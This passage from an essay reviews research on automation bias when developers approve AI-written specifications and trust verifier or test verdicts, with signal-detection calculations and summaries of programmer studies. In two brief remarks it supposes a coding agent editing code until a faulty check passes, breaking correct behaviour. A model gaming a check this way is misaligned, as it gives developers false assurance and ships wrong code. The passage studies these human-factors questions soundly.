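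The drivers ignored warnings that were mostly right, while the medical students obeyed alerts that were wrong half the time. One plausible reason is that the drivers could see the road for themselves, but the students often could not see the danger. Developers who have read the code are like the drivers in this respect, while vibe coders, who by definition have not read it, are like the students.

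An aid may also stop helping when its reliability falls below about 70%, according to Wickens and Dixon's 2007 synthesis of earlier experiments. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) puts the threshold at 70% to 75%. In one of its experiments, students sorted shapes into two categories with an aid that was right 82% of the time, with one that was right 50% of the time, or with no aid. They were slower with the 50% aid than with none. In a further experiment, the aids of different reliability appeared in random order, and an aid's overall reliability then had less influence on performance.

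AI-written specifications are well above that floor on short textbook problems and below it on the repository issues in *SWE-Proof*. If 85% of programs were correct, the Frama-C verdicts would match the program's actual correctness about 42% of the time. That figure is a poor guide because it averages very reliable passes with mostly misleading failures. Developers would do well to treat passes and failures as separate aids, but the mixed-order experiment suggests that people find it hard to track several reliabilities at once.

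### Being able to tell, and being willing to reject

A developer may approve a faulty specification because they can't see the fault or because they are inclined to approve. Signal detection theory distinguishes sensitivity, the ability to tell bad from good, from the criterion, the amount of evidence a person requires before calling something bad.

Suppose three developers each review 100 faulty specifications and 100 sound ones:

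| Developer | Faulty ones rejected | Sound ones rejected | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Criterion (*c*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Ben | 50 | 2 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Cleo | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0 |

The calculation needs only the two rejection rates. A function *z* converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Then:

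- *d′* = *z*(share of faulty ones rejected) − *z*(share of sound ones rejected)
- *c* = −½ × [*z*(share of faulty ones rejected) + *z*(share of sound ones rejected)]

Ben catches fewer faults than Cleo but is much better at telling faulty specifications from sound ones. Ben's positive criterion shows that Ben leans towards accepting, so asking Ben to be stricter might be enough. Cleo needs better evidence or more skill, because being stricter would also lead Cleo to reject more sound specifications.

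Leaning towards accepting can be sensible. If 50 of 1,000 specifications are faulty, Ana would accept 8 faulty ones and reject 152 sound ones, while Ben would accept 25 faulty ones and reject 19 sound ones. Ben's errors do less harm overall unless a missed fault is more than about eight times as harmful as a needless rejection. Whether Ben is complacent therefore depends on what the software is for.

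*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) used these measures to test whether people make the best use of an aid. Eighty students played quality inspectors and judged from the length of bars on a screen whether a product was faulty. Working alone, they had a sensitivity of about 1.8. Half then worked with an aid whose sensitivity was 2.6, and the other half with an aid whose sensitivity was 1.05. The aids showed a red or green cue for each product, and every student had 80 practice trials with feedback to become familiar with their aid.

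With the better aid, students who received no further feedback scored 2.0, not significantly better than when they worked alone. They could have scored 2.6 by following every cue. With feedback after each decision, students scored 2.5. With the poorer aid they scored 1.6, worse than when they worked alone, and feedback did not help. So students relied too little on the good aid and too much on the poor one. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that the students treated the aid as a teammate whose opinion deserved some weight regardless of its quality. They recommend pairing a person with an aid only when each contributes something the other lacks. A developer and a verifier meet that condition in principle, since the verifier can cover inputs nobody would think to try and only the developer knows what the program is for.

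The experiment also defined compliance as how far a person's criterion drops after a red cue, compared with working alone, and reliance as how far it rises after a green one. The same measures would work for developers reviewing code after a verifier failure, after a pass and with no verdict.

People also find a smaller share of faults when faults are rare. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) had 141 students look for a letter T among two dozen similar shapes. Each student's score was the share of Ts found minus the share of screens without a T on which the student reported one. The average score was 0.56 when half of the screens contained a T, and 0.40 when one in ten did. People searching for rare targets give up sooner, and the students who searched longer before answering "absent" tended to score higher (a correlation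 of 0.79). Peltier and Becker cite miss rates of up to 30% among radiologists and up to 95% among baggage screeners, whose targets are rarer still. Earlier attempts to improve detection mostly failed, or made people more willing to report a target, which increased both correct reports and false alarms.

### What to expect of developers

These experiments suggest seven predictions, which follow the developer's three decisions. For approving a specification:

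1. Developers who receive a finished specification will notice fewer missing conditions than developers who judge the requirement without one. In the cockpit and prescribing experiments, people missed more problems with a silent aid than with no aid.
2. As models improve, developers will approve a larger share of the faulty specifications that remain, because faults will be rarer and the model's record steadier. The total can still fall. If faults dropped from 40% to 4% of specifications while the share missed rose from 40% to 60%, the number getting through would go from 16 per hundred to about 2.

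For interpreting a pass:

3. After a pass, developers will search less and find fewer silent defects than developers who see the same code with no verdict. The effect may be stronger than with an ordinary alarm, since a verifier prints an explicit message of success and an alarm is merely quiet.
4. The loss will be greatest when developers have other work competing for their attention and have seen a long run of passes without trouble.

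For adjudication, which alarm research covers least well:

5. After a false alarm, many developers will change correct code or accept the model's change to it. In the laboratory about two thirds of wrong instructions and false alerts had this kind of effect. It should be most common among developers who expect the verifier to be right and have not read the code.
6. After repeated false alarms, developers will ignore later failures, including real ones, by overriding them or relaxing whatever specification stands in the way. Their trust in passes should suffer much less.
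7. Developers who leave routine failures to the model will get worse at telling a code error from a specification error or a missing invariant. This follows from Bainbridge's argument and has the weakest support of the seven.

Changing correct code and ignoring real failures are opposite errors, and a remedy for one could easily increase the other. Developers will make more needless edits if they are told to take every failure seriously, and will let real bugs through if they are told that most failures are spurious. An experiment has to include real failures as well as false alarms, because otherwise a person who dismisses everything gets a perfect score, whether out of good judgement or indifference.

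In an AI-assisted loop, the two errors can also produce the same result. A monitor does nothing to the patient when a nurse ignores it, but when a developer ignores verifier failures, the model may keep editing until the verifier passes. If a developer who is tired of false alarms clicks "accept" without thinking, correct code gets changed, as prediction 5 describes. Counting accepted repairs would therefore not show whether developers trust the verifier too much or have stopped paying attention to it.

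### Why the predictions may fail

Developers can check a specification at their own pace, whereas in Skitka's experiment a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds whether or not the student had reacted. Developers can also give the checking their full attention, and Parasuraman and colleagues found no complacency when monitoring was the only task. If that finding applies to developers, they could avoid complacency by doing nothing else while they check.

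The prescribing experiment is evidence against this hope. Its medical students didn't have a concurrent task like flying an aircraft, but they still showed strong automation bias. Lyell and colleagues suggest that the bias may depend on how hard it is to verify the aid's answer. Checking a drug reference takes more effort than glancing at a gauge. Checking a postcondition can be harder still. To see that "at least as large as every element" is only half of a postcondition, a developer has to think of an incorrect program that satisfies it. If this explanation is right, developers are at greater risk of automation bias than the medical students were, even with unlimited time.

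Developers can investigate more thoroughly than a pilot, who cannot replay an engine fire, because they can run the program, edit a condition and try the proof again. Repeating an identical check adds little, because the verifier will usually return the same verdict for the same reason. Developers need new evidence from a different test, such as running the largest-number function on a list of negative numbers. Alarm research provides little evidence about how often people with this freedom use it, or whether they choose tests that could prove them wrong. Developers can also undo a bad edit once they notice it, whereas a pilot who has shut down the wrong engine may not have time to restart it.

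The predictions about rarity, long runs of passes and repeated false alarms assume that people adjust to an aid's record. But Song and Wolfe's drivers treated warnings of 80% and 50% validity alike, and Wiczorek and Meyer's students kept using an aid that made them worse. Expectations can also outweigh experience. In a warehouse simulation that Zhang and colleagues describe, every participant had an aid that was right 75% of the time, but the experimenters told each of them it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Those told 60% or 75% rated the aid below its true reliability, and those told 90% came closer to the truth. Developers may likewise judge a verifier more by the word "proved" than by its recent verdicts.

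Some apparent automation bias could be an inability to check the output. The cockpit students had instruments that they knew were correct and could read at once, so following a false instruction meant disregarding good evidence. Developers have no comparable instrument to show whether a specification matches their intent. Someone who cannot read formal logic and approves a weak specification has not substituted the model's output for a search for evidence, because they could not have done that search. Better habits of attention would therefore not help them.

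Alarm research mostly deals with yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a product is faulty or an engine is on fire. A developer who rightly takes a verifier failure seriously still has to choose what to change, so they can comply fully with a true alarm and make the wrong repair.

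## Can programmers recognise a wrong specification?

Alarm research predicts that developers who receive a finished specification will overlook faults in it. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to that situation, in which 86 Python programmers judged whether postconditions written by a language model were right. This is direct evidence on approving a specification, but the postconditions were Python assertions, which a program checks as it runs, and the study involved no verifier.

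Each programmer worked through ten short functions from a pool of 26, all taken from HumanEval. For each function, they saw the docstring (the plain-English description at the top of a Python function), the code and one postcondition, and had to assume that the code was right. Every function in the pool had one correct and one incorrect postcondition, both from a collection that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had generated for an earlier study. An English comment described the postcondition in four out of five cases. Two thirds of the programmers were professional developers, their average age was 27, and most had between one and ten years of experience. After dropping answers that took under 20 seconds, Kaufman and colleagues were left with about 720 judgements.

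In this study, a postcondition is incorrect only if it rejects at least one right result, as the over-strict specification of the largest-number function does. A postcondition that accepts every right result counts as correct, however many wrong results it also accepts. The headline figures therefore cover only the fault that causes false alarms, which was much rarer in *SWE-Proof* than missing behaviour.

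### What the programmers caught and missed

The programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct postconditions and rejected 49.0% of the incorrect ones, about the same rejection rate as guessing. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the postcondition was correct or whether they judged it correctly. A team that asked for a second opinion only on low-confidence approvals would therefore gain very little.

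Programmers who caught an incorrect postcondition took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97. On correct postconditions, right and wrong answers took about the same time (103 and 108 seconds). The people who missed faults may have stopped looking too soon, but confirming a suspected fault also takes time, so we can't conclude from these times that more patience would have helped.

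If 13 of every 100 specifications are over-strict, as in *SWE-Proof*, reviewers with these rates would reject about 6 of those 13, but also about 23 of the 87 sound ones. The review would take nearly two minutes per specification and reduce the share that are over-strict from 13% to about 9% of those approved.

The evidence is thinner for weak specifications. The programmers also rated how completely each postcondition captured the function's behaviour. For the correct postconditions, Kaufman and colleagues compared these ratings with a separate score for how many bugs each one could detect, and found a correlation of 0.18. They conclude that developers understand completeness intuitively, which seems generous, since that correlation accounts for about 3% of the variation in the rankings. Averaging several people's ratings would probably give a better guide, but a vibe coder usually reviews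 alone.

### A postcondition that fooled nine in ten

The widest gap between the two versions was for a function called `common`, which returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. Programmers accepted its correct postcondition 92% of the time and rejected the incorrect one 10% of the time. With *a* and *b* for the lists and *r* for the result, the incorrect one amounts to this:

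`r == sorted([v for v in a if v in b and r.count(v) == 1])`

It goes through *a*, keeps each value that is also in *b* and occurs exactly once in *r*, sorts what it has kept, and requires the result to be equal to that. The fault appears when *a* contains a duplicate:

1. Let *a* be [1, 1, 2] and *b* be [1, 4]. The right result is [1].
2. The postcondition meets the first 1 in *a*. It is in *b* and occurs once in the result, so it stays.
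3. The second 1 passes the same test, so it stays too. The 2 is not in *b* and drops out.
4. The postcondition compares [1] with [1, 1] and rejects the right result.

The docstring asks for sorted, unique, common elements, and each word has an obvious counterpart in the formula. `sorted` appears by name, `v in b` covers "common", and `r.count(v) == 1` looks like a check for uniqueness. But that check counts occurrences in the finished result, where 1 occurs only once, so it doesn't remove repeats from the list the formula builds. The docstring's two examples don't expose the fault because their only duplicate is in the second list, where it has no effect.

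The correct postcondition requires every element of the result to be in both lists and the result to be sorted without repeats, but an empty result satisfies this for any two lists. Expert reviewers overlooked the same gap in the Dafny specification that Lahiri discusses. Automated checks in the same work also found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human labelling had missed. The 92% who accepted the postcondition answered the survey question correctly, but in a real project they would have approved a weak specification.

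An empty result also satisfies the incorrect postcondition, and for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it is the only result that does. If a coding agent kept editing a correct function until this check passed, it would have to make the function drop the 1.

### Explanations in English

Mitchell and Shaaban's side-car would present every specification in natural language with an explanation, and Kaufman and colleagues originally set out to study explanations. They preregistered the prediction that comments would help, depending on their quality. Language models wrote the comments, and the researchers checked them and chose four kinds for each postcondition: one that matched it exactly, one that left out a condition, one that added a condition, and one that did both. A fifth version had no comment.

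Comments gave no overall benefit, and even exact comments did not significantly improve accuracy. But with only about 140 answers per version, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several percentage points, so a small benefit remains possible. Exact comments also added reading time. After statistical adjustment, programmers spent about 115 seconds on a postcondition with an exact comment and 94 seconds on one with no comment.

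Incomplete comments may make programmers less accurate and more confident. When the comment left out a condition, programmers judged 54.3% of postconditions correctly, compared with 62.7% when there was no comment. Kaufman and colleagues call this comparison anecdotal. They did find a statistically significant drop in accuracy with incomplete comments relative to exact ones (*p* = 0.037), but they did not correct for testing several differences, so it could be a chance finding. There is stronger evidence that incomplete comments raised confidence, which was 4.25 with them and 3.99 with no comment (*p* = 0.005).

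A plausible reason an exact explanation fails to help is that it restates what the postcondition requires, while the programmer needs to know whether the function should meet that requirement. Someone who hasn't thought about duplicates can overlook them in English as easily as in Python.

Comments can help with a different task, understanding code. In *Viverra*, Wu, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026) added natural-language comments to C programs, stating facts that a verifier had already confirmed. Their study suggests that the comments helped crowdworkers answer selected questions about the code faster and more accurately. Those readers could take the comments as true, at least within the limits that the verifier had placed on the program's size. A developer approving a specification has no such assurance from a comment that describes it, because they still have to judge whether the specification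 is right.

### How people found the faults

To see how programmers reason, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more people to think aloud while judging five functions, each with an exact comment. These included the three functions with the largest gaps in accuracy between the correct and incorrect versions.

Some participants compared the postcondition with the description clause by clause, and others traced the logic. Some tried an example that should pass, or looked for one that would break the postcondition. In 12 of the 50 judgements, participants relied at least partly on a feeling that the postcondition looked right or wrong. Seven of those 12 judgements were mistaken, out of 11 mistakes in total.

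Participants used breaking examples in 18 of the 29 rejections, but in 14 of those 18 they already suspected a fault and used the example to confirm it. They therefore tended to look for breaking examples only after something else had looked wrong. Looking for one could have exposed the fault in the `common` postcondition, but nothing in that postcondition looks wrong enough to prompt the search.

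Comparing clauses works well when something is visibly missing. One participant quickly noticed that a postcondition lacked the requirement that all the inputs be integers. In the main survey, programmers did better on postconditions that contained type checks or arithmetic equalities, and apparently worse on those with "if … then" conditions or conditions on the elements of a list. The last two results are borderline, but they are worrying for formal verification, where such conditions are very common. Both halves of the largest-number postcondition, for example, are about the elements of a list.

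The people who thought aloud did much better than the survey participants. Their combined totals of 29 rejections and 11 mistakes imply that they caught 24 of 30 incorrect postconditions (80%) and wrongly rejected 5 of 20 correct ones (25%). Survey participants caught an average of 49% of the incorrect postconditions for the same five functions. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, and nine of them had more than five years' experience. Still, programmers who had to explain each step to an observer could evidently find most of these faults.

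### Sensitivity and the lean towards accepting

The survey's averages are enough for a rough signal detection calculation, with an incorrect postcondition as the signal. Programmers rejected 0.49 of the incorrect postconditions and 0.26 of the correct ones, so:

- *d′* = *z*(0.49) − *z*(0.26) = −0.03 + 0.64 ≈ 0.6
- *c* = −½ × [*z*(0.49) + *z*(0.26)] = −½ × (−0.03 − 0.64) ≈ 0.3

The programmers' sensitivity is well below the 1.0 scored by Cleo, the weakest of the three imaginary reviewers. They also leaned towards accepting postconditions, but even with a neutral criterion, programmers with this sensitivity would catch only about 62% of the incorrect ones and would reject about 38% of the correct ones. To catch 84% of the incorrect ones, as Ana does, they would have to reject about 65% of the correct ones.

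These numbers are approximate because they pool people and functions that may differ a great deal, which tends to make sensitivity look lower than a typical individual's. Kaufman and colleagues give separate results for the five functions in the think-aloud sessions, and the same calculation on those is revealing:

| Function | Incorrect version rejected | Correct version rejected | *d′* | *c* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
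| `common` | 10% | 8% | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| `has_close_elements` | 18% | 23% | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| `match_parens` | 82% | 82% | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| `choose_num` | 60% | 39% | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| `any_int` | 75% | 18% | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| All 26 functions | 49% | 26% | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Each percentage for a single function rests on perhaps a dozen answers, but programmers clearly could not tell the two versions apart for the first three functions. They accepted nearly everything for `common` and rejected nearly everything for `match_parens`. General trust in machine-written specifications is unlikely to explain why people rejected a correct one four times in five. The mild lean in the bottom row may come as much from how plausible particular postconditions look as from any attitude towards AI.

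### Is this automation bias?

Kaufman and colleagues suggest that their programmers may have been biased towards accepting AI-written specifications, but also that finding a fault in a logical statement may be harder than confirming a sound one. Their experiment can't separate these explanations because it never attributed the same postconditions to a human author. It also had no unaided group, unlike Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment. Such a group would have worked from the requirement alone.

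Older studies show that the same pattern can arise without a language model. In *Understanding User Understanding* (2012), Staats, Hong and colleagues gave 30 students Java classes with conditions generated by Daikon, a tool that monitors a program's runs and proposes conditions that held in all of them. Some of these conditions don't hold in other runs. The students first wrote five conditions of their own to get to know the code. They then misclassified, on average, 9.1% to 31.7% of the correct conditions and 26.1% to 58.6% of the incorrect ones, depending on the class and the university. In all six groups, the error rate was lower for the correct conditions.

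The conditions that most of the students wrongly accepted failed only in unusual cases. One was that reading the top of a stack returns `null` exactly when the stack is empty. That fits how the code is meant to work, but a user can put a `null` on the stack and read it back. Staats and colleagues found no strong link between accuracy and the students' grades, experience or confidence, or the length of the condition. Daikon is also an automated tool, so deference could have played a part. But it isn't a language model, so features peculiar to language models can't be the whole explanation.

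In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested something closer to approving a weak specification. STL, or signal temporal logic, is a notation for what must hold over stretches of time, such as "reach the flag within 20 steps". The 62 participants, most of them with little or no background in formal methods, saw a map for a capture-the-flag game and a specification of how a robot team could move. They had to say whether the specification allowed only winning plans, at least one losing plan, or no plan at all. A specification that allows a losing plan is weak in the same way as one that allows incorrect code.

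Participants were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three answers. They usually recognised valid specifications but usually misjudged those that allowed the team to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suspect that people stopped after finding one winning plan instead of looking for a losing one. No assistant recommended an answer, so the bias did not come from deferring to one. Participants preferred English translations of the formulas, but the translations didn't improve accuracy, which agrees with the result on comments.

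In a follow-up from the same laboratory, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) gave 55 people a similar game with only two possible answers. Some participants had to draw three winning routes before calling a specification valid, or one losing route before calling it invalid. They took about twice as long as the control group, but their accuracy of 66% or 67% was not significantly better than the control group's 62%. So effort alone doesn't explain who catches faults, despite the encouraging think-aloud results. When a specification did permit losing, the people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that correctly followed its rules. They had partly understood what it allowed but had looked at the wrong examples.

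The affirmation bias did not clearly reappear in that experiment either. Whether a specification was valid did not significantly predict whether people judged it correctly. The tendency to accept specifications therefore seems less consistent than the low accuracy, which appears in all these studies. All the evidence from robot games is indirect, because most participants were not programmers and the specifications did not describe code.

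Some people approve a faulty formula because they misread it. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers to translate a simpler temporal logic into English. Researchers got 15% of the formulas wrong and students about 24%. A common mistake was forgetting that "red until green" in this logic requires green to come on eventually; about half of one class of 57 students made it. Writing formulas from English descriptions was much harder, with researchers getting 28% wrong and students 47%. Asking developers to write the specification by hand would remove any deference to the model, but it would also give them the more error-prone task.

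Experience seems to help only a little. Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that years of programming, skill in Python, practice in writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. Experience with formal specifications may matter somewhat more. Siu and colleagues found a modest correlation of 0.28 between familiarity with formal methods and accuracy, and they cite older work on the specification language Z in which years of practice predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. However, the 13 people in their own experiment who knew formal methods were highly confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. Expert review may therefore improve accuracy slightly, but an expert's confidence is not a reason to trust the verdict.

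No one appears to have repeated the Kaufman experiment yet with specifications from current models or with a verifier. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes like the one in `common`, which a careful reader can find in the specification itself. The usual fault in *SWE-Proof* is a missing condition on some other function. To find it, developers would have to ask what else the change was supposed to affect, and none of these experiments gave programmers that task.

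## What do programmers do when the checks pass but the code is wrong?

A developer who approves an incomplete specification can still notice the gap when running or reading the finished code, but by then the automatic checks have passed. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 programmers in that position. The checks were ordinary tests, so the experiment is direct evidence of how people treat passing tests but applies to proofs only by analogy.

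Each participant did six short Python tasks, in two rounds of three. The tasks, such as billing members, timetabling classes and managing waiting lists, could have come from a gym's software. A coding agent wrote the first version of each function. In each round, one function was correct, one passed the checks but had a defect, and one failed the checks. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, reopen the task description and question the agent. They had to get the checks to pass before handing in a function, but they could not see what the checks tested. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functionality.

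Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results (39%). For 34 of the 43 defects they did not fix (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.3 against 4.1 in the first round, and 4.2 against 3.9 in the second).

### Where the checking went wrong

Dissanayake and colleagues used each participant's prompts, test runs and edits to work out how far each of the 71 cases got.

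| Stage | Cases that reached it | Misses since the stage before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | |
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 | 6 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 23 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 5 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 |
| Fixed it | 26 | 4 |

Two more cases ended in a fix without a targeted check, at least one of them because the participant read and edited the code. Deciding where one stage ends and the next begins is partly a matter of judgement. A second researcher independently labelled about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first 75% of the time.

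More than half of the misses happened at one stage. In 23 cases the participant did check, but only in a general way, such as rerunning the example from the task description or asking the agent to check its code. The billing task shows why that so often fails. The function adds up what each member owes. It should count approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the faulty version ignores refunds as well. With some made-up amounts:

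| Test | Right total | Total from the faulty code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An approved charge of 50 | 50 | 50 |
| An approved charge of 50 and a cancelled charge of 20 | 50 | 50 |
| An approved charge of 50 and a refund of 50 | 0 | 50 |

Only the test with a refund exposes the fault. The test with a cancelled charge checks a real requirement, but a participant who ran only that test would become more confident in faulty code. Running it again would not expose the fault.

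Participants fixed the refund defect in 9 of 12 cases, the best result for any of the six tasks. They did worst on a function that merges overlapping classes in the same room, where only 1 of 12 fixed the defect. The faulty code also merged back-to-back classes, so a class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 became a single two-hour booking. The results probably differed because anyone who reads the word "refund" will think to test a refund, while someone reading about merging overlaps has no prompt to try two classes that only touch. The 39% average therefore depends heavily on which six faults the researchers planted.

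Time alone doesn't explain the difference. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the timetable task and 6.1 on billing. Across all the silent defects, they spent longer on the ones they caught (10.8 minutes against 5.8 for the ones they missed), but part of that time presumably went on repairing the code.

In nine of the 43 misses, the participant had already exposed the defect. Five times the participant had evidence of the defect but did not understand what it meant, and four times the participant saw the defect but failed to repair it. A tool that generates tests to reveal defects would not help with either problem unless it also made clear what the correct output should have been.

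### Did the pass stop people from looking?

Alarm research predicted that developers would search less after a pass. This experiment can't test that prediction properly because no group worked on the same code without a verdict, but it does show that nearly all participants searched a little after a pass. Only 6 of the 43 misses looked like simple omission errors, in which a person takes the automatic check as the whole answer. The other 37 followed some further checking, so checking the wrong things explains more of the misses than inattention does.

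The 23 cases of general checking are harder to classify. Some participants reran an example, which is a weak but independent check. Others asked the agent whether its code was right, which comes close to automation bias because it replaces one automated verdict with another. One participant described copying the instructions to the agent and asking it to handle edge cases. By contrast, a participant working on a function that merges duplicate tags noticed that the supplied example never mixed uppercase and lowercase letters, tried an input that did, and saw the code fail.

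Other evidence suggests that people may check AI-written code without asking the right question. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), 16 participants let the AI write their code, and 11 of them then examined it by hand to see whether it was sound and followed the approach they had in mind. Code can follow that approach and still be wrong, for example if the approach leaves out refunds.

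O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, collected 527 accounts from researchers who write code, each about one real task. Over half (52.8%) described running the AI's code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned a review by another person. The 3% may be too low, since "I tested it" counted as running the code unless the account clearly meant a test suite. The accounts are also self-reported. Respondents' confidence in their checking had no reliable link to the kind of checking they described, and was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves.

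A verifier could make the same mistake look more credible. Suppose the postcondition for the billing function requires the total to equal the sum of the approved charges. The faulty code meets it on every permitted input, so the proof succeeds. The specification doesn't cover refunds, so reading the proof would reveal nothing about them. The developer needs to compare the specification with the task description and ask what happens to a refund. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had a clear list of requirements for that comparison, which a vibe coder may not have.

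The tasks differed from everyday work in ways that could make participants miss more or fewer faults than they would in practice. Each involved a single function, which makes faults easier to find than in a large project. Half of the code that initially passed the checks was faulty. In *SWE-Proof*, auditors overturned nearly a third of the passing patches, so half is not absurd for repository work, but current agents rarely get functions this short wrong. If people look less carefully when faults are rare, they would miss a larger share of them in practice. On the other hand, one participant admitted trying less hard because the tasks felt low-stakes.

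### Learning that the agent can be wrong

After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done. In the second round they fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, up from 10 of 36. They were no more likely to go beyond the compulsory checks, which they did in about 92% of cases in the first round and 91% in the second. But their checks exposed the defect in 20 cases, up from 15, and they recognised it in 19 of those 20, compared with 11 of the 15 in the first round.

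Practice and suspicion may each explain some of this. One participant, after failing a task that had seemed to go well, concluded that the questions might contain a trap. Few developers get their work marked after three functions, so the second-round figure probably overstates how well developers do in everyday work.

A visible failure might also make people more vigilant. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. The 24 cases came from twelve people and the 11 from only six. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty (*p* = 0.02), and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive evidence that vigilance fades quickly.

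There is reason to doubt even that. If a failure made people more careful and a success then made them less careful again, their performance should have returned to its normal level, but 9% is far below it. Participants who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure fixed 14 of 36 (39%). This baseline is imperfect because half of those cases came in the second round, when everyone had already seen a failure in the first. Still, one correct task is unlikely to leave people much worse at finding defects than if they had seen no failure. The six people in the smaller group may have been weaker or less careful. In the flight simulations on complacency, people took about 20 minutes to become worse at noticing failures, which also makes such a large drop after one task surprising.

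Every visible failure reflected a real bug, and a comment told the participant what the problem was. Verifier failures are often less reliable as signs of a bug and less clear about its cause, so they may not make developers more attentive in the same way.

### Skill, confidence and thoroughness

Participants who rated themselves more skilled in Python fixed more of their silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with coding agents made no detectable difference. By contrast, Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that skill in Python helped programmers judge postconditions.

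The two results may both be right. Judging a postcondition requires only a verdict, whereas these participants also had to repair the code, and skill could help them invent a test, read its output and make the repair. The sample also included people who could write only simple scripts. But there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so one more fix would have changed either group's rate by seven or eight percentage points. The correlation was 0.34 (*p* = 0.041), and the apparent effect of skill could still be due to chance.

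The less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. This matters for vibe coding, which lets people produce software they could not have written and may not be able to judge.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their ratings of confidence. Thoroughness ratings averaged 4.1 out of 5 when participants caught the defect and 3.5 when they missed it. Among the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, the rating was 0.93 points higher for the one they caught. The ratings were useful only for comparisons within one person, because people who habitually gave high ratings did not check more than people who gave low ones. Participants also gave the ratings after finishing, when anyone who had just found a bug had good reason to feel thorough, so it is unclear whether the same question would work as a warning before approval.

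### The effort of checking

Choosing the right things to check takes thought, and several studies from 2026 try to measure how much. They deal mainly with mental load, so they provide only indirect evidence about missed defects.

In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 computer science students read short Java programs, with or without Google's Gemini to explain them. Every three to five seconds, a small motor on the student's arm or shoulder buzzed, and they pressed a button in response. Slow presses suggest that the main task is using up mental capacity. With Gemini available, reactions were 11.2% slower overall, yet the students did not rate the work as significantly more demanding. They also understood the programs no better, scoring 3.22 out of 4 on a quiz after reading with Gemini's help and 3.23 after reading without it.

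Reactions were still 6.9% slower during the quiz, when students could no longer use Gemini. White and colleagues suspect that students had built a weaker understanding of the code while reading it with help. The quiz scores don't show this, but they were too close to the maximum to reveal much. Extra load can also mean deeper engagement. It is safer to conclude that an explanation gives the reader a second text to deal with, and that the reader may not notice the extra effort. A developer who receives a specification with an English summary is in a similar position. In the Kaufman experiment, exact comments lengthened reading time without clearly improving accuracy.

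*When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared working without AI to three ways of getting help from the same model, using 60 participants and three Python tasks. AI help reduced workload, saved time and improved correctness. But stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and the work of verifying the AI's output partly accounted for the rise. Fan and colleagues measured that work with an index that combines failures, the time before the code first compiled, repeated rewriting, pauses and switches between activities.

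A hard task can also produce some of those signs, and pauses can be useful. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants weren't typing for 62% of the time they spent on silent defects they fixed, compared with 43% for those they missed. Logs can't show what they were doing during the pauses, but they may well have been reading or thinking. If an interface made checking easier by eliminating pauses, programmers might also check less.

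AI can also reduce effort. *AI Assisted Coding Registered Report* (2026) links its results to programmers letting the model produce the code. Skin conductance, a measure of arousal, correlated with performance when people coded alone but not when they used AI. This need not contradict the reaction times of White's students, who only had to read. AI spares people from composing code when they write, but when they read, it gives them an additional explanation to compare with the code.

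Developers may put more effort into checking when they are responsible for the result than they do in a laboratory. In interviews for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), practitioners described spending more effort on verifying and justifying AI output because they had to answer for it. One reported going through results line by line and said their mental load had not eased. Such accounts cannot show whether the extra effort catches more defects, and reading line by line is a poor way to find a requirement that is missing from the output.

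Engineers surveyed for *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) described moving from doing the work to supervising it. The survey's figures showed a change in the balance between creating and verifying, but not an increase in reviewing code. If reviewing stays level while the model produces more code, each function gets less of the developer's attention, so it matters more which cases the developer chooses to test, such as a particular refund or pair of back-to-back classes.

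## What do developers do when the verifier reports a failure?

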